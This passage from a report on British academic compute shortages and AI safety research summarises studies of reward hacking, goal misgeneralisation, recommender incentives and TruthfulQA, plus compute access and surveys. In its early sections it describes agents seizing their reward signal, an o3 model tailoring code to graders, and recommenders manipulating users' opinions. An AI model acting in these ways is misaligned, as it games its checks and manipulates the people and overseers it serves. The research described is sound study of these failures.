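3. Take a policy that gives every action some chance, and draw the flat surface through it for each reward function. If the two surfaces differ, some small step away from the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.
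4. Every small enough step leads to another policy that the system could follow, so the reward functions are hackable. To be unhackable, they must have the same surfaces and increase in the same direction, which means they rank all policies identically.

Looking only at nearly optimal policies does not help, because small steps are possible among those too. But if the robot cannot randomise, it has only eight cleaning plans. The paper's second theorem is that a finite list like this always has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still distinguishes between some of the policies.

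*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from Edinburgh and Stanford, derives the first theorem as a special case of a wider theory about systems that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. It also corrects what it calls a minor oversight in the second theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or as all equal, so a proxy that differs from the true reward is either useless or hackable.

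*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict, and applies it to only two policies: a reference policy and the best policy for a corrected proxy. Comparing so few policies is one way to avoid the impossibility result.

The strict definition of hackability limits what the theorem means in practice. Two rewards count as a hackable pair if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training would never find those policies. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low proxy score and a high true one, but the paper notes that a robot is very unlikely to learn to do that. The paper also cites experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who trained systems on flawed proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

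The team wrote a program to list the possible rankings of policies in tiny environments, and reported using nothing more powerful than a personal laptop with integrated graphics. In an environment with two situations and two actions, there are four fixed policies and 24 ways to order them. Reward functions can produce 12 of these orderings.

Cohen and Osborne, at Oxford, and Hutter, at the Australian National University, considered a reward that is accurate to begin with. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an AI agent as its reward.

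The agent has to learn from experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. The two are the same as long as nobody interferes. If the agent held a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera, it would receive the full reward whatever the box displayed. According to the paper, no observation can refute the idea that the signal itself determines the reward, so the agent has reason to take control of the signal. Cohen and Hutter went further in an article for The Decoder and argued that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

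The argument is about an idealised agent that plans far ahead and works out what causes its reward. The interview also discusses the objection that real trained systems may not aim for reward. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues are some evidence against that objection, since later versions of the model acted more on what they believed a grader would reward. But choosing the style of code that a grader scores highest is much less drastic than seizing control of the grader.

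Everitt and colleagues offered a way to check, before anyone builds a system, what it could have an incentive to control. Of the five authors, Carey was at Oxford and the other four were at DeepMind, one of them also at the University of Toronto. They used causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from each variable to those it affects. One variable is the system's decision and another is its goal. The system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the goal.

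One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the system may have reason to change those opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The paper proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing the opinions no longer affects the reward. This works only if the model's predictions do not reflect the effect of posts the user has already read.

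The paper also applies the diagrams to fairness. In an invented example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade, so the most accurate model will respond to race even if it is given only the school. Gender has no effect on grades in the example, so the model has no incentive to respond to it. Hiding the school from the model removes its incentive to respond to race.

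An incentive can exist only if there is a path, whatever the numbers behind the diagram. A path does not guarantee an incentive, and the diagram cannot show how strong one would be. Designers also have to know what causes what before they can draw the arrows. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), one of two preprints merged into the paper, had corrected an earlier approach in which an agent could have an incentive to control things it could not affect. Everitt has also used the diagrams, with various co-authors, to study whether a system would let people interrupt it and whether it would tamper with its own reward. A diagram like the one for recommended posts has only a few variables, so a researcher can check it by hand.

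### A small network with the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. This can happen even when the reward is exactly right, and their paper gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. Langosco and Krueger were at Cambridge, Pfau at Edinburgh, Sharkey at Tübingen and Orseau at DeepMind. The project grew out of AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings together volunteer research teams, and Krueger joined after the first preprint, so it did not begin as a British laboratory's project.

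The main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores. The team trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

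Running right and collecting the coin had always gone together in training, so the reward did not distinguish between them. When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomness increased this further. The agent that had only seen the coin on the right still responded to it somewhat, missing it less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

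The team also checked what the agent was aiming for. The agent's network chooses actions and also estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. When the team made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, past the spot where its estimates were highest. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall" or "get the coin".

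Other games produced similar results:

- A mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent that earned reward only for opening chests, and needed a key for each one, collected far more keys than it could use.

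A small network was enough because the effect occurs whenever the agent plays well enough to cope with unfamiliar levels and its training contains an easier goal that usually leads to the same reward. Neither condition requires knowledge of language or of the wider world. The network was a standard design for processing images, with no memory of earlier frames.

Each training run took about 30 GPU-hours on a V100. Training GPT-3 took about 120,000 times as many GPU-hours on the same type of chip. The paper does not name the machine, but JADE 2 would have been well suited to the work. Within its limits on single-GPU jobs, one user could have trained a hundred of these agents in a little over two weeks, using less than 0.1% of the GPU-hours the machine could supply in a year.

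Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found the same behaviour. They also found that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the ACE method learned to pursue the coin even though the coin had always been on the right during training. That agent's task was easier because it could keep learning in the new levels, without rewards, whereas the original agents never saw those levels before the test.

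### The tests of GPT-3

TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans, is the main counterexample to the claim that British academics were shut out of work on the largest models. Lin and Evans were at Oxford and Hilton was at OpenAI. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

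A language model learns to predict text that people have written, so it may reproduce false beliefs that people often repeat. TruthfulQA calls such answers imitative falsehoods and suggests that larger models should produce more of them, because they are better at predicting text.

They tested four families of models and judged the answers by hand. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family, using the standard prompt for the three GPT families.

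| Family | Parameters | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million → 175 billion | 37.0% → 20.4% | 14.2% → 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million → 6 billion | 43.6% → 26.8% | 10.3% → 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million → 1.5 billion | 35.4% → 29.3% | 12.4% → 20.8% |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million → 2.8 billion | 58.0% → 54.0% | 8.0% → 19.1% |

In every model family, the largest model gave fewer true answers than the smallest. A prompt that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful raised its score to 58%, the best result for any model. A person who answered 250 of the questions scored 94%.

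The last column complicates the finding. "No comment" counted as true because it asserts nothing false, and small models often gave vague or irrelevant answers. Larger models gave more false answers, but also more that were both true and informative. Vagueness does not explain the whole result, because the larger models still did worse in a multiple-choice version, where a model could not avoid the question. None did significantly better than guessing in that version.

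The choice of questions was another possible source of bias. The authors selected 437 of them by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right, which put that model at a disadvantage. However, its average truth score was also lower than the smallest version's on the other 380 questions, 0.28 compared with 0.38. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although the authors had not used it to choose questions. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

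Lin, Hilton and Evans ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. Hilton worked at OpenAI, and Lin and Evans thank the company for academic access. The three also used the API to fine-tune a smaller, 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 to judge whether answers were true. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 90% to 96% of answers from models it had not seen in training.

The tests took very little compute. If each question, with its prompt and answer, came to 300 tokens, running all 817 questions with the six prompts used on the largest GPT-3 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training the model had taken about 600,000 times as much. Even at 1% of an A100's peak speed, those tests would have needed only 46 GPU-hours. Judging the roughly 15,500 answers from all the models and prompts was a bigger job, which would have taken one person about 130 hours at half a minute each.

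Two Oxford researchers could study GPT-3, one of the largest models of its time, without a supercomputer because their method needed only the model's answers and the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The method did not show whether GPT-3 contained the correct information when it gave a false answer, and the paper noted that interpretability research could not yet reliably determine this.

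An updated version of the paper includes other groups' tests of newer models, including DeepMind's Gopher, OpenAI's InstructGPT and a model from Anthropic. These results changed the main finding, because truthfulness in these families rose again with size among the largest models. InstructGPT had additional training on human preferences, Anthropic had built a prompt asking for honesty into its model, and DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily for quality. Without the prompt, Anthropic's model showed the original trend.

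Scores improved slowly with model size. If InstructGPT's trend continued in a straight line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters, more than 500 million times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 95% for a person. The researchers expected faster progress in practice. The newer results supported their original suggestion that fine-tuning and better prompts would improve truthfulness more than size alone. They also show how academics could help study models they couldn't access, by writing tests for companies to run.

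### Compute and access across the papers

None of the five papers needed more than one GPU at a time on a British machine. UCL's tests of BLOOM and OPT-175B could count as a sixth safety paper, although they were about implied meaning and only loosely about safety. They ran on sixteen A100s, but the OPT-175B tests took no more GPU-hours than training about six CoinRun agents.

The two studies of very large models, at Oxford and UCL, examined what the models wrote or the probabilities they gave to different answers. Neither looked at a model's activations or changed how a developer trained it. They therefore contradict the broad claim that British academics could not study large models, but not the narrower claim that they could not study how such models work inside or how training shapes them. Whether a lack of compute led the other authors to theory and small models is a separate question.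 *Agent Incentives* had DeepMind authors, and a lack of compute cannot explain why they chose theory, since their employer had plenty.

Two neighbouring fields, uncertainty estimation and formal verification, also used modest amounts of compute. Uncertainty estimation tests whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common method is to train about five copies of a network and measure how much they disagree, which takes about five times as much compute as training one. For a network the size of the CoinRun agent, that would be about 150 GPU-hours. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output stays within set limits for a whole range of inputs. In the worst case, the time an exact proof takes grows exponentially with the size of the network, so researchers mostly worked on small networks. Even a machine many times larger than JADE 2 would not have let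 them verify GPT-3.

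## What ways round the shortage were there?

For safety research, the most useful way round the shortage was to use a model someone else had trained. OpenAI offered GPT-3 over the internet from June 2020, and by July 2022 researchers could download a model of the same size. British academics could also apply for time on European supercomputers, rent GPUs in the cloud, borrow a company's machine or collaborate with one. Some of these routes provided far more compute than a British machine would have, but mostly to people in the right field or with the right contacts.

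### European supercomputers

The largest documented award went to physicists at Imperial College London, who worked with DeepMind on neural networks for quantum chemistry. According to the UK government's 2023 compute review, they received 850,000 GPU-hours on JUWELS Booster, a German supercomputer. Baskerville would have needed 5.6 months to supply those hours with all 208 of its A100s and no other users, or 6.3 months with its original 184. JUWELS Booster had more than 3,700 A100s and could have supplied them in under ten days.

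Their network, FermiNet, takes the positions of all the electrons in a system and calculates the wave function, which determines how likely that arrangement is. The software samples many arrangements, works out the average energy and adjusts the network to lower it. No approximation can go below the true minimum energy, so a lower energy is always better, and the method needs no outside data. *Discovering Quantum Phase Transitions with Fermionic Neural Networks* (Cassella, Sutterud and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a gas of 27 electrons. The electrons spread out evenly at high density and formed a crystal at low density, although the researchers had given the network no information about this change.

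The review says that this research would have been impossible in the UK, but its account is slightly muddled. It links the grant to work introduced in 2020, the year of the first FermiNet paper. JUWELS Booster was still "newly installed" in December 2020, according to *VeloxChem* (2020), a notice from the Swedish supercomputing centre ENCCS, so the grant must have supported later work. Some of that work ran in Britain. Cassella and colleagues thank Baskerville, ARCHER2 and two other British facilities, and do not mention JUWELS.

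Lee's Imperial news item, *Quantum Monte Carlo meets Machine Learning*, reports that the project also had about 300,000 GPU-hours on Baskerville, costed at around £200,000. It lists the German grant as 10 million GPU-hours, but the unit should probably be core-hours, which the European scheme used. A JUWELS Booster server has 48 CPU cores and four GPUs, so 10 million core-hours equal about 830,000 GPU-hours, close to the review's figure.

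Spread over a year, 850,000 GPU-hours would have occupied 47% of Baskerville or 30% of Wilkes3. Britain had the chips, but a British panel could hardly have given one group about half of a machine that was already 82% in use. According to a case study from Baskerville, much of the group's research would have been impossible without Baskerville, which was one of only two machines with A100s open to the group when it first applied. Both the German and the British awards seem to have mattered.

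Training GPT-3 at 40% utilisation would take about 700,000 A100 GPU-hours, less than the German grant. So a British academic could, at least once, get enough compute to train a model of that size without a company's help. A team training a language model would also have needed time for trial runs, and would have had to persuade a panel that mostly judged physical science.

PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, shared out time on several countries' largest machines. British researchers had taken part in 20% of its projects since 2010, according to a 2023 review. PRACE accepted 43 of 61 proposals in one call (PRACE, 2021) and 31 of 62 in the next (PRACE, 2022). Only three of these 74 awards were in mathematics and computer science. One of the others went to Peter Falkingham of Liverpool John Moores University, who simulated how humans and dinosaurs leave footprints.

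It is unclear how many computer scientists applied. Those who did had to wait. The second of these calls closed on 4 November 2021, and successful applicants could start on 1 April 2022. The Imperial group later won time on Vega, another European machine, from March 2023, according to EuroHPC JU's *Neural Wave Functions for Correlated Electrons*. But access was temporary. The 2023 review expected many of the European systems open to British researchers to close by 2027, and Britain had no right to use their successors.

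### Nvidia's Cambridge-1

In July 2021 Nvidia opened Cambridge-1, a $100 million supercomputer in England with 640 A100s. That was twice as many as Wilkes3 had, more than Wilkes3 and Baskerville had together, and more than the 384 used to train BLOOM.

Safety researchers had little chance of using Cambridge-1, because Nvidia reserved it for healthcare and the life sciences. *UK's most powerful supercomputer launched to accelerate research in AI and healthcare*, published by King's College London, describes it as the first supercomputer Nvidia had built for outside researchers. The university was a founding partner, as was Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust.

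King's College London and UCL used the Cambridge-1 supercomputer to train models that generate artificial 3D brain scans, with the aim of helping doctors recognise disease. The models learned from tens of thousands of real scans of people of different ages and with different conditions. King's College London's *Synthetic brain 3D image creation AI models powered by Cambridge-1 supercomputer* says that King's and Nvidia staff developed the models together, with money from UKRI and the Wellcome Trust, so the partnership supplied engineers as well as chips. Cambridge-1 cut the training time from months to weeks, according to King's College London's *AI brain images realistic enough for medical research* (2024).

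The researchers paid nothing for the machine, but the 2023 review called this kind of access "ad hoc, preferential" and warned that important public research could not rely on it in the long term. Nvidia chose the field and the partners, and academics elsewhere could not apply through a regular competition.

### Renting GPUs, and getting them free

Anyone with a budget could rent GPUs from a cloud company within minutes. In 2021 and 2022 Amazon's standard American price for a server with eight A100s was $32.77 an hour, or about £3 per GPU-hour at the 2021 exchange rate. Cambridge charged £0.55 per GPU-hour. The table compares the two prices for jobs of different sizes.

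| Job | A100 GPU-hours | Amazon | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL's tests of OPT-175B | 183 | £540 | £100 |
| Largest standard Baskerville job | 7,680 | £23,000 | £4,200 |
| The Imperial group's JUWELS grant | 850,000 | £2.5 million | £470,000 |
| BLOOM's final training run | 1.08 million | £3.2 million | £600,000 |

Older chips cost less. Training a hundred of the game-playing agents in Langosco and colleagues' study would have taken 3,000 V100 GPU-hours, or about £6,700 at Amazon's price, which a group with a grant could afford. The £23,000 in the second row was about a year and a half of a doctoral student's minimum stipend at the time, a lot to spend on one experiment that might fail.

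Cloud companies gave discounts to customers who committed for years or accepted that their jobs might be interrupted. Some users told the 2023 panel that moving data out of a cloud was expensive, which made it hard to change supplier. For the Imperial group, price was one obstacle and, according to the review, the lack of fast enough links between GPUs in commercial clouds was another.

Companies gave some of this compute away. In 2016, Takeda's *Microsoft accelerates data science at The Alan Turing Institute* announced $5 million in Microsoft cloud credits for the institute. At $3.06 an hour, a typical later price for a V100, the credits would have bought 1.6 million GPU-hours, more than a third of what JADE 2 could supply in a year. A year after opening, the institute had 37 PhD students and 117 fellows and visiting researchers, according to Microsoft. Split equally, the credits would have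 let each of them run one V100 for about 14 months. That was generous for ordinary projects but far too little for a large model, unless most of the institute pooled its credits.

The gift also served Microsoft's interests. A Microsoft employee who was a visiting fellow at the institute wrote that the company wanted the institute's researchers to take a "cloud-first approach".

Google's TPU Research Cloud, announced in 2017 under another name, lent researchers Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for free. Applicants did not need to belong to a university, let alone one in a particular consortium. In return, Google expected them to publish their results and report how the chips had performed. Loans were for limited periods. TPUs also worked best with Google's own software, so a group that used PyTorch might have had to rewrite its programs. The scheme could support large projects. EleutherAI,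 an online group of volunteer researchers, used it to train GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, in about five weeks. By the usual formula, the training took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, which all of JADE 2 could have done in nine days.

### Working with a company

An academic who worked with a company might get access to its engineers, unreleased models and sometimes machines. The 2023 review warned that this meant some loss of independence. It is hard for a researcher to criticise a model if the company that owns it can end the project.

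Partnerships with companies did not always bring compute. The Imperial group developed its programs with DeepMind, whose parent company, Google, owned some of the world's largest AI machines, but the review says the project's industrial partners could not give it access to their internal systems. DeepMind contributed people and software, and put a version of FermiNet online for anyone to use.

Some people, including the compute review's chair, Zoubin Ghahramani, held posts at both a university and a company. David Pfau, one of FermiNet's inventors, is a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and a visiting professor at Imperial, according to Princeton University. He listed both affiliations on the paper by Cassella and colleagues and on *Neural Wave Functions for Superfluids* (Lou, Sutterud and colleagues, 2023). Doctoral students could also take internships at companies. An intern might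 use thousands of chips for a few months, but usually needed the company's approval to publish and lost access on leaving.

The review gives no example of a company that stopped a British academic from publishing. The best-known dispute was in the United States. In late 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the names of Google staff off it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru lost her job over the dispute, although Google described her departure as a resignation. Her co-authors at the University of Washington were free to publish, and the paper appeared in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Google's restriction applied to its employees, but an academic who needed its machines or data to finish the work might have been less free to publish.

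TruthfulQA reported an unflattering result about GPT-3 with OpenAI's help, so companies don't always stop such papers. But they rarely announce the ones they do stop, so published work is a poor guide to how often they interfere.

### Models that other people had trained

Until May 2022, none of the main Western laboratories let outsiders download a general language model trained with as much compute as GPT-3. Researchers could send questions to GPT-3 or download a much smaller model. The table gives the main releases and the memory needed to run each model at two bytes per parameter.

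| Date | Model | Parameters | Terms | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | API only, with a waiting list until November 2021 | None for the user |
| June 2021 | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | 6 billion | Free download for any use | 12 GB |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20 billion | Free download for any use | 40 GB |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 175 billion | On request, for non-commercial research | 350 GB |
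| July 2022 | BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | Free download, with some harmful uses banned | 352 GB |

OpenAI's API made it cheap to test GPT-3's behaviour. In 2021 OpenAI charged six cents per thousand tokens for the largest version. Asking it all of TruthfulQA's questions with six different prompts would have cost about $90, assuming 300 tokens per query. Until November 2021, the waiting list for access was a bigger obstacle than the price. OpenAI also controlled how long the model stayed available. It withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can now repeat the early experiments on them.

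Researchers could study GPT-J's activations and change its parameters as well as read its answers. The model fitted on a single JADE 2 GPU. Fine-tuning all its parameters would have taken about 84 gigabytes of memory at 14 bytes per parameter, plus working space. One JADE 2 server had 256 gigabytes, which was well above this. From the middle of 2021, compute did not prevent a British group from doing detailed work on a fairly capable language model. Google's T5, which had up to 11 billion parameters, had been available earlier, but Google had trained it to fill gaps in text rather than to continue it as GPT-3 did.

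GPT-NeoX-20B needed two JADE 2 GPUs to run. EleutherAI trained it on 96 A100s that the American cloud company CoreWeave provided for free. The run took about 11 weeks, or 176,000 GPU-hours, less than the 300,000 that the Imperial physicists received on Baskerville. A British university could therefore have trained a model of this size on a British machine in 2022, if Baskerville's staff had agreed to a job three times the usual limit and the university had found people who could run it.

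OPT-175B and BLOOM gave outsiders the parameters of models as large as GPT-3. Meta judged each request for OPT-175B, but BLOOM and the smaller OPT models needed no such approval. UCL's researchers were testing both OPT-175B and BLOOM by October 2022, five months after OPT-175B's release and three months after BLOOM's. Researchers still had to find 350 gigabytes of GPU memory to run either model, and only the last few months of the period were left.

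In August 2022, GovAI's *Future of compute review* proposed a way to share large models without each group needing enough memory to run them. It recommended that if the government set up a national compute fund, the fund should also host trained models behind an API, including models from private laboratories, so that outside experts could look for failures. GovAI preferred this to open release for models that people could misuse. The owner of an API can monitor for misuse and block it, but can't control copies of a model on other people's machines. As an example of misuse, GovAI cited scientists who had used a drug-discovery system to search for poisons instead of medicines and found molecules that the system predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

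GovAI expected AI research to depend increasingly on models that outsiders could reach only through APIs. A shared API would have helped academics test how a model behaved, but they would have needed it to return activations too if they wanted to study why the model behaved that way. OpenAI's API did not return activations.

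## Did the shortage cause the turn to small models and theory?

The shortage probably made some British academics run smaller experiments than they wanted. There is little evidence that it pushed anyone into theory, which British safety researchers were already doing before large language models existed. Most people who linked scarce compute to safety worked on AI policy, and they worried mainly that nobody outside the companies would check the largest models. Lack of access to closed models hindered such checks at least as much as lack of compute did.

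### Who made the claim

Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of GovAI sent the review panel their evidence, *Future of compute review*, in August 2022. They were "particularly worried" that the compute divide would leave outside experts less able to scrutinize large models. They argued that the need for research into how AI systems fail would grow as those systems made more important decisions in people's lives.

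A separate submission, also called *Future of compute review*, came from Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with two Cambridge researchers and two employees of the AI company Anthropic. They asked for more academic compute, especially for research on safety, security and beneficial uses of AI. They wrote that there was evidence of "substantial latent demand for compute among academic researchers", meaning that academics would use more if they could get it. When the government's review came out, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues criticised it in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* for lacking adequate strategies for the responsible use of compute.

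The UK government's review made the link to "oversight and safety" in a single sentence. Its main examples of academic AI projects short of compute involved brain scans and quantum chemistry. The government still describes the problem more broadly, and its *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* refers to an "acute under-provision" of public compute for AI.

None of these documents argued that scarce compute had turned British academics into theorists. Heim and Anderljung wrote that academics "may be more interested in theoretical questions" than in building large systems, and gave this as a possible reason to provide them with compute instead of money. If they were right, some academics used little compute because they preferred theory.

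### What British academics said about their choices

Few British academics have said publicly why they chose one project over another. The most direct statement comes second-hand from the UK government's panel, which heard from researchers that using commercial cloud at scale cost so much that it was "limiting the ambitions of the problems they can address". The panel did not say how many researchers reported this, or whether any of them worked on safety.

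The Alan Turing Institute wanted to build a large language model for the public sector, the Turing Foundation Model, and to train hundreds of PhD students in the process. According to the review, the compute required put such models out of reach for British researchers. So some British academics did want to work on very large models, and compute was a serious obstacle for them. But they aimed to build a model rather than to find out how models fail.

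Other academics kept their subjects and found different machines. The brain-scan researchers at King's and UCL used Nvidia's Cambridge-1, and the Imperial physicists used a machine in Germany. Both groups had well-connected partners. A doctoral student who was short of compute might have picked a smaller project, and probably nobody would have recorded the decision.

David Krueger's group at Cambridge is the best-documented example from AI safety research. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger* describes a $200,000 grant in February 2021, when the group had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state of the art. That page says the money was for computing, while the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) says it was also for PhD students. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $1 million in general support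 for the group from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

At the launch price, the smaller grant would have bought about one server with eight A100s. The larger grant would have bought five such servers, with nothing left for salaries. The figure of two GPUs per member probably covers only the group's own machines, because Cambridge academics could also apply for time on JADE 2 and the Wilkes clusters. Still, private donors thought the shortage was serious enough to give money to relieve it.

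Krueger knew before taking the job that industry had more resources. In *AI x-risk reduction*, a post about choosing a university over a company, Krueger listed this among the main arguments for joining a company, along with the chance to influence the companies expected to build the most advanced AI. Krueger called these good reasons, "but far from definitive".

In *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger described recruiting talented people who cared about the problem and seeing what happened. The group's seven PhD students largely directed their own research, and there was no fixed programme that a lack of GPUs could have disrupted. The papers Krueger co-authored in this period, on reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, used proofs and small networks. A group with few GPUs might well produce such papers, but so might students who found those questions interesting.

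### The falling share of academic teams

Besiroglu and colleagues provide the best statistics on what happened to academic research as compute use grew. They used a database of about 650 notable machine learning models and counted a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories produced around 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers produced around 81% in 2022.

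Companies have more users, so a list of widely used models would favour them. To reduce this bias, the researchers left out models notable only for being widely used or deployed. The fall from 65% to 10% is also too large to be explained by how the models were chosen, but it shows only who trained the large models. An academic laboratory could have trained a slightly bigger model every year and still dropped out of the top quarter, because companies were increasing their compute faster.

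To study research topics, the researchers took about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest areas of machine learning from OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy use of compute, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale". When these words became 10% more common in an area, the share of papers by academic-only teams fell by 1.73%. In language modelling, it fell by 2.76%. If the overall relationship stayed proportional, the words would have to become almost 60% more common for the academic share to fall by a tenth.

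Counting words is a rough way to measure compute. The list includes "memory", "size" and "days", which also appear in papers on work that doesn't need a large machine. The researchers report that the overall pattern held when they made reasonable changes to the list.

The academic share of papers can also fall while academics publish more. Suppose academics write 80 of the 100 papers on a topic one year, and companies write the other 20. A few years later, academics write 120 and companies write 80. The academic share has fallen from 80% to 60%, although academics are writing 50% more papers.

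Collaboration lowers the academic-only share too. TruthfulQA, for example, would not count as an academic-only paper, because one of its authors was at OpenAI.

The correlation could have several causes. High costs may have kept academics out of areas that needed more compute. Companies may have moved into areas with commercial promise, such as translation, and brought their machines. They may also have hired the academics already working in those areas. Each of these would produce the same pattern in the abstracts, and all three could have happened at once.

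Besiroglu and colleagues write that academics turned to work needing less compute "in response" to the growing divide. The reasons they give for the divide include a lack of money and engineers and poorer access to clusters, but also the greater variety of academic research, much of which never needed large machines. Their figures are worldwide, so they cannot show whether Britain was unusual.

### The Georgetown survey

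Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers for *Resource Democratization* (2024), mostly in June 2022. Everyone they invited had published or worked in AI in the United States. They received 123 partial responses and 410 complete ones, including 274 from academics and 120 from people in industry.

The survey's address list had about 31,000 entries. If the survey went to all of them, fewer than 2% of people replied, so the results depend heavily on who chose to answer.

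When asked about their most significant project of the past five years, 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If the budget for their current project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

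The answers about changed plans support the claim more strongly. Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, and more than half had rejected one for that reason at least once (43% said they never had). Researchers rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people.

Revising a project could mean using a smaller model, as the claim suggests, but it could also mean running fewer repetitions or waiting longer for results. The survey did not distinguish between these. Cutting an experiment down to eight GPUs is also a smaller change than switching to proofs, which takes different training and usually different interests.

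In the survey, academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project. This seems to conflict with the finding by Besiroglu and colleagues that teams with industry authors at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had hardware five times as powerful in 2021, but GPU-hours don't account for each GPU's speed. The survey also grouped together everything above 500,000 GPU-hours, so the training runs for BLOOM and GPT-3 would have fallen into the same category. It was therefore better for comparing typical researchers than for comparing the few who used the most compute.

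The more compute respondents used, the more they feared that a shortage would stop them contributing to AI research in future. The few academics who used the most were more concerned than any other group. An academic who wanted to study very large models would probably have had more in common with them than with the average respondent, but there were too few of them to draw firm conclusions.

The survey's designers think most academics had adapted. Two of them told AIhub, in *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that did not need much. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". The same person would have liked more compute, but thought there were several lifetimes' worth of other projects to do.

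The low level of concern in the Georgetown survey is hard to interpret, because someone who gave up on large models in 2019 might truthfully report in 2022 that compute was not a problem, and so might someone who had never wanted to use them. If both worried and contented academics counted as evidence that the shortage caused the turn to small models and theory, no survey could count against that claim. To test it, researchers would need to ask people what they had wanted to study before they chose a field, and the Georgetown team did not follow anyone over time.

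British academics may have felt the shortage more than Americans did. Gilbert + Tobin's *So you want to build a world leading AI leading economy* reports that British researchers ranked GPUs as their first priority, while Americans put people first. Part of the difference probably comes from the survey questions. Technopolis Group and the Turing Institute surveyed British researchers for a review of research infrastructure, so the respondents were already thinking about machines. The Americans were asked how they would spend a larger project budget. Neither survey reported separate results for safety researchers.

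### Other explanations

Before mid-2022, outsiders could not have examined GPT-3's activations, however much compute their university had. The public could not use DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla or Google's PaLM, even through an API. A university could have avoided these restrictions only by training its own large model.

Academics did take up large models when companies and other groups released them. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied Google's BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, although some of that increase came from the growth of the conference and some of the authors worked for companies. UCL researchers were testing OPT-175B and BLOOM within months of their release. However, several British A100 machines had opened in the year before those tests, so it is unclear how much of the UCL work was due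 to the open models and how much to the new compute.

Companies were also less open with their code. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, the same researchers estimate that an all-academic team had an 81% chance of releasing its code, compared with about 49% for an all-industry team. Whittlestone and her co-authors took both obstacles into account in their submission, asking for API access to trained models as well as more compute.

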